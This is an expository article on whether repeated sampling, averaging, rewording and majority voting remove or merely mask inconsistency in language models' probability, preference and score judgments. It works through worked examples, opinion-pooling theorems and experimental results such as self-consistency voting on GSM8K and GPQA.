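# Whether sampling, averaging or changed prompts remove inconsistency in language model judgments or only mask it

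## What inconsistency in a model's judgments is, and what removing it would mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of writing to predict which words come next. People now use these models to make judgments as well as to write. For example, a model might estimate the chance of an event, choose the better of two essays, price a hotel room or score an answer out of ten. These judgments are often inconsistent. A model may put the chance of an event at 70% and the chance of its opposite at 45%, or change which of two essays it prefers when their order is swapped.

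The usual remedies for inconsistency are simple. Users ask the same question many times and take the average or majority answer, ask it in several wordings, or reword it. These methods remove some inconsistencies and only hide others. Distinguishing the two requires a few definitions. A judgment is any answer in which a model states a probability, a preference, a value, a score or a verdict. A call is one independent request to a model, with no memory of other requests.

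### How one prompt gives many answers

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The next token is then, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it, the result of a weighted random choice. A setting called temperature controls how much the weights count. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

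pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model can output only two tokens, "70" with a score of 2 and "60" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned distribution unchanged, it outputs "70" 73% of the time. That share rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. Near zero, the model outputs the top-scoring token almost every time, and *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) treats that limit as deterministic.

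Each token also depends on the ones before it, so an answer is a series of linked draws, as *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) points out. An early draw can affect everything after it. This matters most for models that write out reasoning before giving a number. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) sampled five openings of reasoning for the same case and drew several probability estimates from each. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates came from differences between the openings.

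Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove inconsistency. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, at temperature zero and on a fixed version of the model, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed when she ran the same setup again. Most reasoning models don't let the user set the temperature at all, as Potash (2026) notes in *Latent Coherence*. Even where a low temperature reduces the variation between repeated judgments, it may not change their average. In an essay-scoring audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the sampling temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge model, but average severity moved by at most 9 points in 1,000 between temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

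Each reply a model gives to one exact prompt is a single draw from a distribution of answers, so we need to study that distribution, including its spread and long-run mean.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for inconsistency. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the literature in *Consistency in Language Models* and found definitions that cover different aspects of behaviour and sometimes contradict each other. Judgments can be inconsistent in four ways that are worth distinguishing.

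Sampling noise is variation between a model's answers to exactly the same prompt. For example, a model asked which of two cover letters is stronger may pick the first in one chat and the second in a new one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare pairs of responses on 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict, and on the worst task 56% did. He had picked pairs of similar quality, which makes this a stress test.

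Suppose a model is asked many times "What is the chance that the 8:15 is late?" and many times "How likely is it that the 8:15 will be late?", and its average answer moves from 30% to 40%. This is a wording effect, a shift in the average answer when the prompt changes form but not meaning. The definition uses the average because any two single replies may differ by noise alone. Yagubyan compared majority verdicts under two equivalent prompt templates and found that they differed in a quarter of cases. Some of those differences are probably noise, because each majority rested on only 20 calls, and for a close pair 20 calls can produce a majority for either side.

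An order effect is a change in a model's answer when the same options appear in a different order. For example, a model might recommend a Thai restaurant over an Italian one when the user lists the Thai one first, but switch to the Italian one when the order is reversed. In Yagubyan's data, GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to whichever response came first on 21 of 29 tasks. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be due to chance.

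The last kind of inconsistency appears between answers to two different questions. Suppose a model gives a parcel an 80% chance of arriving by Friday and, in another call, a 70% chance of arriving by Saturday. These estimates can't both be right, because every parcel that arrives by Friday has also arrived by Saturday. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) reports a starker case from GPT-4. On a multiple-choice arithmetic problem, the model named option C when asked for the correct answers, and C, D and E when asked for the incorrect ones.

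A set of judgments is coherent if they can all hold at once under the rules that apply to them, such as the laws of probability or a single ranking. The residual is the measured gap between what a rule requires and what the answers give. For the parcel, it is 10 points.

The kinds of inconsistency overlap in real data. "The label is X" and "the label is not X" differ in both logic and wording. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on items that carry exactly one of three labels. On average, the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation was off from one by 0.064. But its probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by nearly as much, 0.060. Some of what looks like a failure of logic may therefore be sensitivity to phrasing, and Li and colleagues acknowledge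 that they had no paraphrase control to test this.

### Splitting an answer into three parts

A simple equation sorts out which of this averaging can reach. It comes from Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, an audit of what models say a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and it carries over to other judgments:

answer = best-fitting coherent value + persistent discrepancy + sampling noise

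The best-fitting coherent values are the answers that obey the rules and lie closest, in squared error, to the model's long-run mean answers across all the questions in the set. The persistent discrepancy is the difference between each mean and its fitted value. Sampling noise is the difference between the answer from a single call and the long-run mean for that question, so its mean is zero by definition.

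If we ask each of two models, in separate calls, for the chance of rain tomorrow and the chance of no rain, each model's two answers should add up to 100%. This is separate elicitation. In joint elicitation, both questions go into one call, where the model can see how they relate.

| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean for rain | 70 | 70 |
| Long-run mean for no rain | 30 | 45 |
| Sum of the means | 100 | 115 |
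| Best-fitting coherent pair | 70 and 30 | 62.5 and 37.5 |
| Persistent discrepancy | 0 and 0 | +7.5 and +7.5 |

If single answers from either model vary around their means with a standard deviation of 15 points, the sum of one pair has a standard deviation of about 21. A pair from K that adds up to 80 or 120 is therefore not unusual, and a pair from L will add up to 100 or less roughly one time in four, which makes L look more consistent than it is. One pair is not enough to tell the models apart. Averaging 100 calls per question reduces the standard deviation of the sum to about 2 points, so K settles near 100 and L near 115. L's excess of 15 points is its persistent inconsistency, the part that remains however many more calls are averaged.

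L's answers establish only that the total excess is 15. The equal split into 7.5 and 7.5 results from using squared error, and it doesn't show which answer is wrong or by how much. Perhaps 70 is right and 45 is far too high, or perhaps the true chance of rain is 20%.

"Persistent" also needs a qualifier, because an excess that remains when one prompt is repeated could still disappear under another wording. Potash sets a stricter test than Ford and colleagues. He asks some questions once in each of three wordings and counts as persistent only what remains after he subtracts the variation across all three. His "rewording noise" therefore combines ordinary sampling noise with wording effects, so his figures don't measure the same thing as those from an audit that repeats a single prompt.

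The strongest current models don't closely resemble Model L, because they pass this check easily. Potash found that the probabilities seven recent models gave to the possible states of an unknown added up to one with a median error of 0.02 or less, and the failures he found involved longer chains of inference. Jev is more like Model L. Li and colleagues put every question to it twice, and averaging the repeats moved its mean violation only from 0.064 to 0.063. Two calls are not many, but they also estimated that noise alone would produce a mean violation of just 0.013 in a coherent system.

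### What counts as removing it

A remedy removes an inconsistency if it brings the persistent part to zero, within measurement error, even on held-out checks. A held-out check is a coherence rule, wording or order that the remedy was not built to satisfy. A remedy masks an inconsistency if it makes the reported answers look consistent while the inconsistency remains, so that another question, wording or order still brings it out.

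Averaging is enough for Model K, because K has no persistent inconsistency. For Model L, someone might divide both answers by 1.15 and report 61 and 39. These add up to 100, but so would any two positive numbers rescaled in this way. If the model still gives 45 when asked again for the chance that tomorrow stays dry, the rescaling changed the reported number but not the model's judgment.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of check on Jev. When they asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. They rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, then compared them with those Jev gave when it saw the same three labels as a multiple-choice question, a format the rescaling had not used. The gap between the formats was 0.091 before rescaling and 0.096 after, so by the definition above, rescaling masked the inconsistency. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B,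 however, rescaling reduced the gap from 0.131 to 0.085.

The Qwen result fits neither definition neatly. Many remedies will have a similar effect, shrinking the residual, even on a held-out check, without eliminating it. This is best called reduction. "Within measurement error" also needs careful interpretation, because a small study can easily miss a real inconsistency. Potash's estimate of the persistent residual for Claude Opus 5.5 is 0.00, but its 95% interval runs up to 0.14 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p), or about 3.5 percentage points near 50%. That result is compatible with either perfect coherence or a modest lasting inconsistency.

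### What it is that might be consistent

A model's consistency can refer to its single calls, to the procedure that combines many calls, or to whatever the model represents internally, and it can be consistent in one sense but not another. In Yorke's reruns, a fifth of the individual outcomes changed, but the overall score for the 500 prompts moved by only about a point because the changes largely cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome differed between the first two runs, 56 shifted towards one contestant and 49 towards the other. This variation is acceptable for ranking the two contestants, but not for using the verdicts individually, for example as training labels. Model K similarly has unreliable single calls and a sound average.

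Behavioural tests look only at prompts and answers, so they give direct evidence about the call and the procedure. Conclusions about the inside of the model require a further inference. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) makes that inference openly, taking the behaviourist view that beliefs are to be identified from inputs and outputs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) resists it, arguing that a model can store the information that Paris is the capital of France without being in any state that should be called a belief.

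Smolin and Wilder take the behavioural approach further than most. They gave each model 16 related prompts about each of 500 cases, in three fields, then inferred a single hidden number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked held-out answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They call the number a degree of belief because it predicts behaviour, and leave open what sort of internal state, if any, a belief requires. In weaker models, they found answers that all tracked one hidden number but expressed it on mismatched scales. L's outputs, which add up to 115, could have the same explanation, with one estimate of the weather behind both replies and a distorted conversion of it into "no rain". The same total is also possible if L holds no single estimate at all.

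The inconsistency measured in a model's judgments depends partly on how its probabilities are obtained. When Li and colleagues took Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities from the scores of its first token, those for a statement and its negation summed to less than 1. The sum was slightly more than 1 when they had the same model write its probabilities out.

This makes "self-consistency" a misleading name for a popular form of aggregation, which means combining several answers into one. Self-consistency voting samples several reasoned answers to one question and keeps the most frequent. Whatever its effect on accuracy, it never compares answers to different questions. If we ask L ten times whether it will rain and ten times whether it will stay dry, "yes" might win the first vote nine to one and the second six to four, so the two winning answers would contradict each other. Novikova and colleagues report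 that other papers use the same term for explanations that stay stable when the input varies, or for agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer.

### Coherent answers can be false

Suppose Model K is forecasting for a desert town where it rains one day in fifty. Its answers of 70 and 30 are still coherent, but they are useless as forecasts. Coherence concerns whether the answers fit together, while accuracy concerns whether they match the world. Answers must be coherent to be fully accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Model L's answers cannot both be right, because their errors must total at least 15 points, whereas K's may be right or wildly wrong.

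Potash could measure both consistency and accuracy because each of his questions has an exact answer. In each of the seven models, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because if two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one is wrong. But even where the residual was close to zero, the direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Some of this error arose because many of the questions required the models to guess what words like "usually" mean in numbers.

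Repetition can make consistent but false judgments look more trustworthy. The judge models in *LLM Judges as Raters* gave highly repeatable essay scores, but each judge was biased in its own direction, so "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The problem is worse for preferences, because the model's answers have to be checked against what a person actually prefers. Ford and colleagues say that a model could pass their audit, with one set of values that fits every answer, and still assign prices the traveller would never agree to. They used no human data, so they cannot tell how often that happens.

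## What averaging and voting can and cannot do in theory

### Repeating one prompt

When a user sends one prompt n times and averages the replies, only the sampling noise cancels. If single replies have a standard deviation of s and the calls are independent, the variances of the noise add up, and the sum of n replies has a variance of ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = ns² / n² = s² / n

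With s at 15 points, the noise in the average is 1.5 points after 100 calls and 0.15 after 10,000. Averaging doesn't reduce Model L's persistent discrepancy or any other bias that is present in every reply. The Bayesian sampler, a psychological model of probability judgment, assumes one such bias, a pull towards 50%.

The formula fails when replies influence each other. If a user repeats the question within one chat, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and it may repeat them. If the noise in any two replies has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average approaches 0.1s² instead of zero. With s at 15 points, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 4.7 points, however many replies are averaged. Asking the question in separate calls avoids this problem.

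### Spreading the calls over several wordings

Repeating one prompt also leaves any wording effect in place, because the wording never changes. Using several wordings allows their effects to cancel. Suppose a user draws m wordings at random from a large set of equivalent ones and sends each of them n times. Let t be the spread between wordings, meaning the standard deviation of their long-run average answers. The overall average then contains m wording effects, which contribute t²/m to its variance, and mn noise terms, which contribute s²/(mn):

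variance of the average = t²/m + s²/(mn)

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes both terms in a longer formula that also covers test items, judge models and the interactions between them. The table shows the typical error, in points, for three ways of using 100 calls.

| Use of 100 calls | s = 10, t = 10 | s = 10, t = 2 |
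|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 calls | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 wordings, 10 calls each | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 wordings, 1 call each | 1.4 | 1.0 |

For a fixed number of calls, the noise term stays the same, so only using more wordings can reduce the error. More wordings help a lot when t is as large as s, and little when t is small. The same logic applies to averaging over both orders of two options, except that there are only two orders, so using both leaves no sampling error from the choice of orders.

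Messing's own data suggest that t is sometimes small. In a safety benchmark scored by three judge models, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score. But another 12.4% came from the interaction between wording and judge, because the same rewording shifted different judges by different amounts. Someone who uses a single judge has to count that interaction as part of t. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. These are shares of the uncertainty in a score averaged over many items. When a rewording raises some answers and lowers others, the effects mostly cancel out in that average, but not for a user who needs one particular answer.

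To measure t, a user has to repeat each wording. If ten wordings get one call each, and s and t are both 10, the replies will have a standard deviation of about 14, and the user can't tell how much of it is noise. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how much small changes to a prompt alter a model's accuracy, has the same problem and treats its figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), 12 models each answered 10 creativity prompts 100 times, and variation within a model made up 10% to 34% of the total.

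*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the two by estimating s from 10 repeats of one prompt and t from 30 variants of it at temperature zero. Temperature zero removes most of the noise, but it returns a prompt's most likely answer, which can change much more than the average when the prompt is reworded. Suppose a prompt gives 70 in 55% of calls and 40 in the rest, and a rewording reverses those shares. The average falls by 3 points, from 56.5 to 53.5, but the answer at temperature zero falls by 30, from 70 to 40.

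An average over wordings estimates the mean over the set they came from, so the choice of set matters. Messing requires all the wordings to measure the same thing, with the same task, answer format and level of reasoning, and would treat a switch from a direct answer to written-out reasoning as a separate design choice. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) includes that switch among its prompts, which it treats as a sample of commonly used strategies. Both choices are defensible, but Messing's gives an average over ways of phrasing a question, while the paper's gives an average over ways of using a model. Averaging does not remove the effect of anything that all the prompts in a set share, or of anything the user never varies, such as the model itself.

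A smaller error in each average also doesn't guarantee that the averages are consistent with each other. Suppose someone asks Model L both questions with each of ten templates. If the two answers sum to 115 under every template, the two averages also sum to 115. Averaging removes the excess only if other templates give sums far enough below 100 to offset it.

### Why means preserve coherence

Taking the mean of coherent probabilities never makes them incoherent. Suppose n calls each give probabilities to several outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and each call's probabilities add up to one. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that call i gives to outcome j. The means then add up to

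Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ = (1/n) × n = 1

The proof only swaps the order of two sums. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) also gives it for weighted means. The same reasoning works for inequalities. If every call gives a parcel at least as high a chance of arriving by Saturday as by Friday, so does the mean.

Averaging also can't repair a shared fault, since the mean's residual is the average of the individual residuals. In Pettigrew's example, Amira, a flu expert, gives a probability of 0.5 to the next pandemic coming in 2019 and 0.1 to it not coming then. Her colleague Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. With a weight of 40% on Amira's opinion and 60% on Benito's, the means are 0.32 and 0.40. Amira's probabilities fall short of one by 0.4, Benito's by 0.2 and the means by 0.28. Averaging would have brought the total to one only if one expert had overshot and the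 other had fallen short, by amounts that cancelled after weighting.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out a theorem about rules that combine the answers to each question separately and preserve any set of opinions that everyone shares. With three or more possible outcomes, the only such rules that always return coherent probabilities are weighted means with the same weights for every question. A user who drops the highest and lowest reply to each question, or gives more weight to replies that the model marks as confident, can therefore get an incoherent result even when the answers within each call are coherent.

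Even the mean is only guaranteed to preserve rules that add probabilities. It can break the multiplication rule, under which the chance of both a storm and a power cut equals the chance of a storm times the chance of a power cut if there is a storm.

| | Storm | Power cut if there is a storm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the calls | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The other half | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 41% |

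Every call here is coherent, but the averages break the multiplication rule by 16 points, since 50% of 50% is 25% and the average joint probability is 41%. If all three answers were averaged, an inconsistency that no call contains would show up in an audit. Averaging only the unconditional probabilities and calculating the conditional one from them avoids this, and gives 41/50, or 82%. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe the same failure in a panel of three economists. Each economist estimates output per worker, the number of workers and GDP, and each one's figures multiply correctly. The panel's average output per worker times its average number of workers is €3,090 billion, but its average GDP is about €3,016 billion.

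### Medians and log-odds

Many people prefer the median to the mean because one outlier of 0% or 100% hardly affects it. Others average log-odds, which give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, such as 1% versus 2%. Both methods can turn coherent answers into incoherent ones. The table shows three calls about a race with three runners.

| | Ann wins | Beth wins | Cara wins | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
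| Call 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Call 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Call 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mean log-odds, converted back | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

Each runner gets a chance of 0.1 in two of the three calls, so each median is 0.1, and together the medians leave 70% of the probability unassigned. More calls don't help if the model gives these three sets of answers equally often, because each runner's median stays at 0.1.

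The log-odds of 0.8 are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the log-odds of 0.1 are −2.20. Each runner has one value of 1.39 and two of −2.20. Their mean is −1.00, which converts back to a probability of 0.27.

Neither problem arises with two complementary outcomes. If the median answer for rain is 60%, the median for no rain is 40%, and the log-odds of the two differ only in sign. Checking such pairs will therefore never reveal an inconsistency created by a median or a log-odds average. Medians can also be safe with more outcomes. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List show that medians stay consistent if an odd number of voters can be ordered so that the answers to each question only rise or only fall. The same voter is then in the middle on every question, so the medians are that voter's answers. Calls that differ only in how bad a storm they predict might fit such an order, but the three calls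 about the race can't.

Geometric pooling is a standard way to make probabilities averaged on a logarithmic scale add up to one. It takes the geometric mean for each outcome, then divides each mean by their total. In the race, each geometric mean is 0.2, so dividing by the total of 0.6 gives each runner a third. The results add up to one whether or not the original answers did. For Amira and Benito, with the same weights as before, geometric pooling gives 0.496 and 0.504.

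But this guarantees only one rule. Suppose the user merges Beth and Cara into "someone other than Ann". The three calls now give Ann 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the merged option 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Geometric pooling then gives Ann 0.27 instead of 0.33, simply because the user grouped her rivals together. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this as a general defect of geometric pooling that the ordinary mean avoids.

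The same paper describes a separate defect in the mean. Updating each opinion on new evidence and then averaging gives a different result from averaging first and then updating. In the storm example, updating each call on the news that there is a storm gives 90% and 10% for a power cut, with a mean of 50%. Updating the averaged probabilities instead gives 82%. The paper adds that no pooling formula can avoid both defects. It also mentions critics who reply that an average is nobody's belief and needn't behave like one. That may justify using the average as a summary of opinion, but anyone who bets on the numbers still loses money if the numbers are inconsistent with each other.

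### Majority votes

Suppose a user asks a model three yes-or-no questions about an essay: is it well argued, is it well written, and is it both? Over repeated calls, the model's answers fall into three patterns, each equally often.

| | Well argued | Well written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the calls | yes | yes | yes |
| A third of the calls | yes | no | no |
| A third of the calls | no | yes | no |
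| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every call is coherent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) traces it to legal scholars who noticed it in courts with several judges. Two of three judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a different two that the defendant's conduct would breach it, so only one judge finds both and holds the defendant liable. More calls make the contradiction more likely to appear. With 101 calls per question, the model's majority verdicts on the essay would almost always be yes, yes and no.

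The "yes" vote shares of 67%, 67% and 33% would be coherent as probabilities, since they are means with each "yes" counted as one and each "no" as zero. The contradiction appears only when the user turns each share into a yes-or-no verdict, so a user who can work with the shares should keep them.

List and Pettit prove that changing the size of the majority doesn't solve the problem. They show that no rule can always give complete and consistent verdicts if it accepts any combination of rational voters, treats all voters alike and applies the same standard to every proposition. Weighted means meet the corresponding requirements for probabilities. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* reports that only dictatorship, where one voter decides everything, meets them for yes-or-no verdicts.

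The user can avoid the contradiction, but each way of doing so has a drawback. The user could vote on the first two questions and derive the third, so that the essay counts as both well argued and well written. The verdicts are then consistent, but if the user asks the third question directly, two calls in three still answer "no". This would mask the inconsistency, and the outcome also depends on which questions the user puts to the vote. The user could instead require a larger majority. List and Pettit show that with three propositions, accepting only answers that more than two thirds of voters support can't produce a contradiction. In the essay example, no answer gets more than two thirds, so the user gets no verdicts.

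Majority votes between pairs of options can form a cycle. Suppose a third of a model's calls rank three hotels as A, B, C, a third as B, C, A and a third as C, A, B. A beats B by two to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after Nicolas de Condorcet, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* names as a pioneer of the field. Such a cycle in a model's majority preferences doesn't show that any single call was irrational. Average scores never form a cycle, because numbers always have an order, but here the three hotels could easily tie.

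The best argument for voting also comes from Condorcet. If each voter has the same chance above one half of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that a majority vote estimates the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that voting can systematically lock in wrong answers when the errors of language models are strongly correlated.

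In the 2026 paper, Dietrich and List allow for shared causes of error, such as misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better on questions where the voters tend to be competent, but their accuracy usually stops short of 100%. Suppose a model favours the right answer on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the wrong one on the rest. Voting can bring its accuracy close to 80% but no higher. If the majority were right on every question, its verdicts could never contradict each other, because true answers are consistent. So if firm majorities on matters of fact conflict, at least one of them is wrong, and adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

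### When each call takes a viewpoint

So far we have treated each call as a voter who answers every question. In separate elicitation, one group of calls answers the question about rain and another group answers the question about no rain. Their mean probabilities are sure to add up to 1 only if both groups contain the same mix of opinions.

Suppose that on each call a model takes one of two coherent viewpoints. The wetter viewpoint puts the chance of rain at 80% and no rain at 20%, and the drier one puts them at 40% and 60%. The question may or may not affect how often the model takes each viewpoint.

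| | Wetter viewpoint when asked about rain | Wetter viewpoint when asked about no rain | Mean for rain | Mean for no rain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same frequencies | 50% of calls | 50% of calls | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Shifted frequencies | 75% of calls | 37.5% of calls | 70 | 45 | 115 |

In the first row, two single replies can clash badly. If the model answers the rain question from the wetter viewpoint and the other question from the drier one, the replies are 80 and 60. Averaging removes this inconsistency completely. The second row has the same averages as Model L, although each viewpoint is coherent. More calls would only make the excess of 15 points more certain.

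If the two viewpoints put the chance of rain at r₁ and r₂, and the model takes the first with frequency w when asked about rain and v when asked about no rain, then

excess over 100 = (w − v)(r₁ − r₂)

Here that is 0.375 × 40, or 15. The excess is zero if the question doesn't affect the frequencies, or if the viewpoints agree. In their 2014 survey, Dietrich and List show more generally that a weighted average can break the addition rule if the weights differ between events. They have experts with different specialities in mind, but the mathematics is the same.

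So if each call answers from one of several coherent viewpoints, and the question doesn't affect how often each viewpoint occurs, averaging will remove violations of any rule that only adds probabilities. If the question changes those frequencies, averaging will generally leave some violations. Even with fixed frequencies, medians and majority votes can contradict each other, as in the race and essay examples.

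There is some reason to think that models work this way. Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in estimates came from differences between openings of reasoning, which suggests that one view of a case can become fixed early in a call. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that models learn to simulate many characters in their first phase of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a commentary on their proposal, the result is a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation so far can affect which one replies. If so, the phrasing of a question may affect it too. But the proposal is about character, so it gives only weak support for claims about estimates of rain.

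One test is to ask both questions in one call. Both answers would then come from a single viewpoint, so they should always sum to 100. But a model without a stable estimate of the weather could also pass this test by making the second number fit the first.

The spread of separate answers is more informative. If the question changes how often the model takes each viewpoint, the answers about rain should cluster around 80 and 40, and those about no rain around 20 and 60. Each rain cluster then pairs with a no-rain cluster to total 100, and only their sizes should differ. If the clusters don't pair up this way, at least some viewpoints are incoherent, or the model distorts them when it converts them into numbers.

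An experimenter could also hold the viewpoint fixed by having the model write assessments of the weather before it sees either question. The experimenter would then give the model every assessment with each question in separate calls, so that both questions start from the same mix of assessments. If the excess fell from 15 to zero, a shift in viewpoint would be the likely cause. If it stayed at 15, the cause would have to arise after the assessment.

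## Experiments that ask the same question many times

Experimenters can check the effect of repetition when a question has one right answer. Voting over repeated answers brings a model closer to the truth on some of these questions, but on others it only brings the model closer to its own most common answer.

### Self-consistency voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, when language models often failed at school arithmetic. The method builds on chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Models usually produced a single line of reasoning by taking the most likely token at every step. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 lines of reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer.

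In one problem used by Wang and colleagues, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? When Google's PaLM chose the most likely token at each step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled answers reached the correct 25 by different routes. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. The method relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that sound lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones do.

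On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of every model they tested, including these four:

| Model | Most likely token at each step | Vote of 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The gains were smaller on commonsense questions, where PaLM improved by 1.7 points on one test and 6.3 on another. LaMDA could barely join the last letters of four words, and its accuracy on that task was 8.2% with or without voting.

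Voting over different prompts helped less. With LaMDA on GSM8K, a vote over 40 orderings of the worked examples reached 19.2%, and a vote over three different sets of examples reached 18.6%. But each answer was built from the most likely tokens under its prompt, so the answers lacked the variety that sampling brings. The comparison therefore doesn't show what varying the prompt would add to a vote over sampled answers.

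Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy on GSM8K was much higher when more samples agreed with the winning answer. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign that a model is unsure. They noted that they use "consistency" in a slightly different sense from earlier work on models that contradict themselves.

### Bias, variance and "error-incoherence"

A vote count doesn't show how much of a model's error repetition could remove. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting the error on each question into two parts:

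error = bias² + variance

The Brier score measures the error in a model's forecast, meaning the probabilities it gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. It is the sum of the squared gaps between those probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Bias² is the Brier score of the model's average forecast. Variance is the average squared distance between single forecasts and that average.

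They tested averaging on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They collected 320 samples for each question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. They measured the remaining variance by comparing ten non-overlapping groups of the same size. The variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, while the bias stayed the same.

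The variance formula predicts this for independent calls, so the result mainly confirms that the calls behaved independently. On a second, logarithmic error measure, the bias fell slightly as the groups grew. Hägele and colleagues attribute this to a small constant they add to the probabilities to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Their variance can also include more than sampling noise, because their standard GPQA set-up changes the example questions in the prompt between samples.

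They call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". If a question has a bias² of 0.2 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 60%. Averaging 30 calls cuts the variance to 0.01 and the total error to 0.21, so error-incoherence falls to about 5%. The averaged forecast is more accurate than a single one, but its remaining error is nearly the same every time.

Error-incoherence does not measure whether a model's answers are logically coherent. If Model L gave 70 for rain and 45 for no rain on every call, its variance and error-incoherence would both be zero, yet its answers would still contradict each other. Conversely, suppose a model puts 100% on one of two options on each call and picks the right one in 90% of calls. Its probabilities always add up to one, but its error-incoherence is 90%, because for answers of this kind the measure equals the model's accuracy.

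The measure does indicate where averaging can help most. In tests of several reasoning models, Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. When they split each question's samples at the median reasoning length, the samples with longer reasoning also had higher error-incoherence, though their accuracy was similar.

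### When the most common answer is wrong

Averaging forecasts doesn't change their bias, but voting can lower accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often this happens on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. He drew 64 samples per question from two small models without special training in reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with a single sample's accuracy. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. He had fixed his main prediction, a rate of at least 33%, before analysing 151 of the questions. On those, the rates were 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

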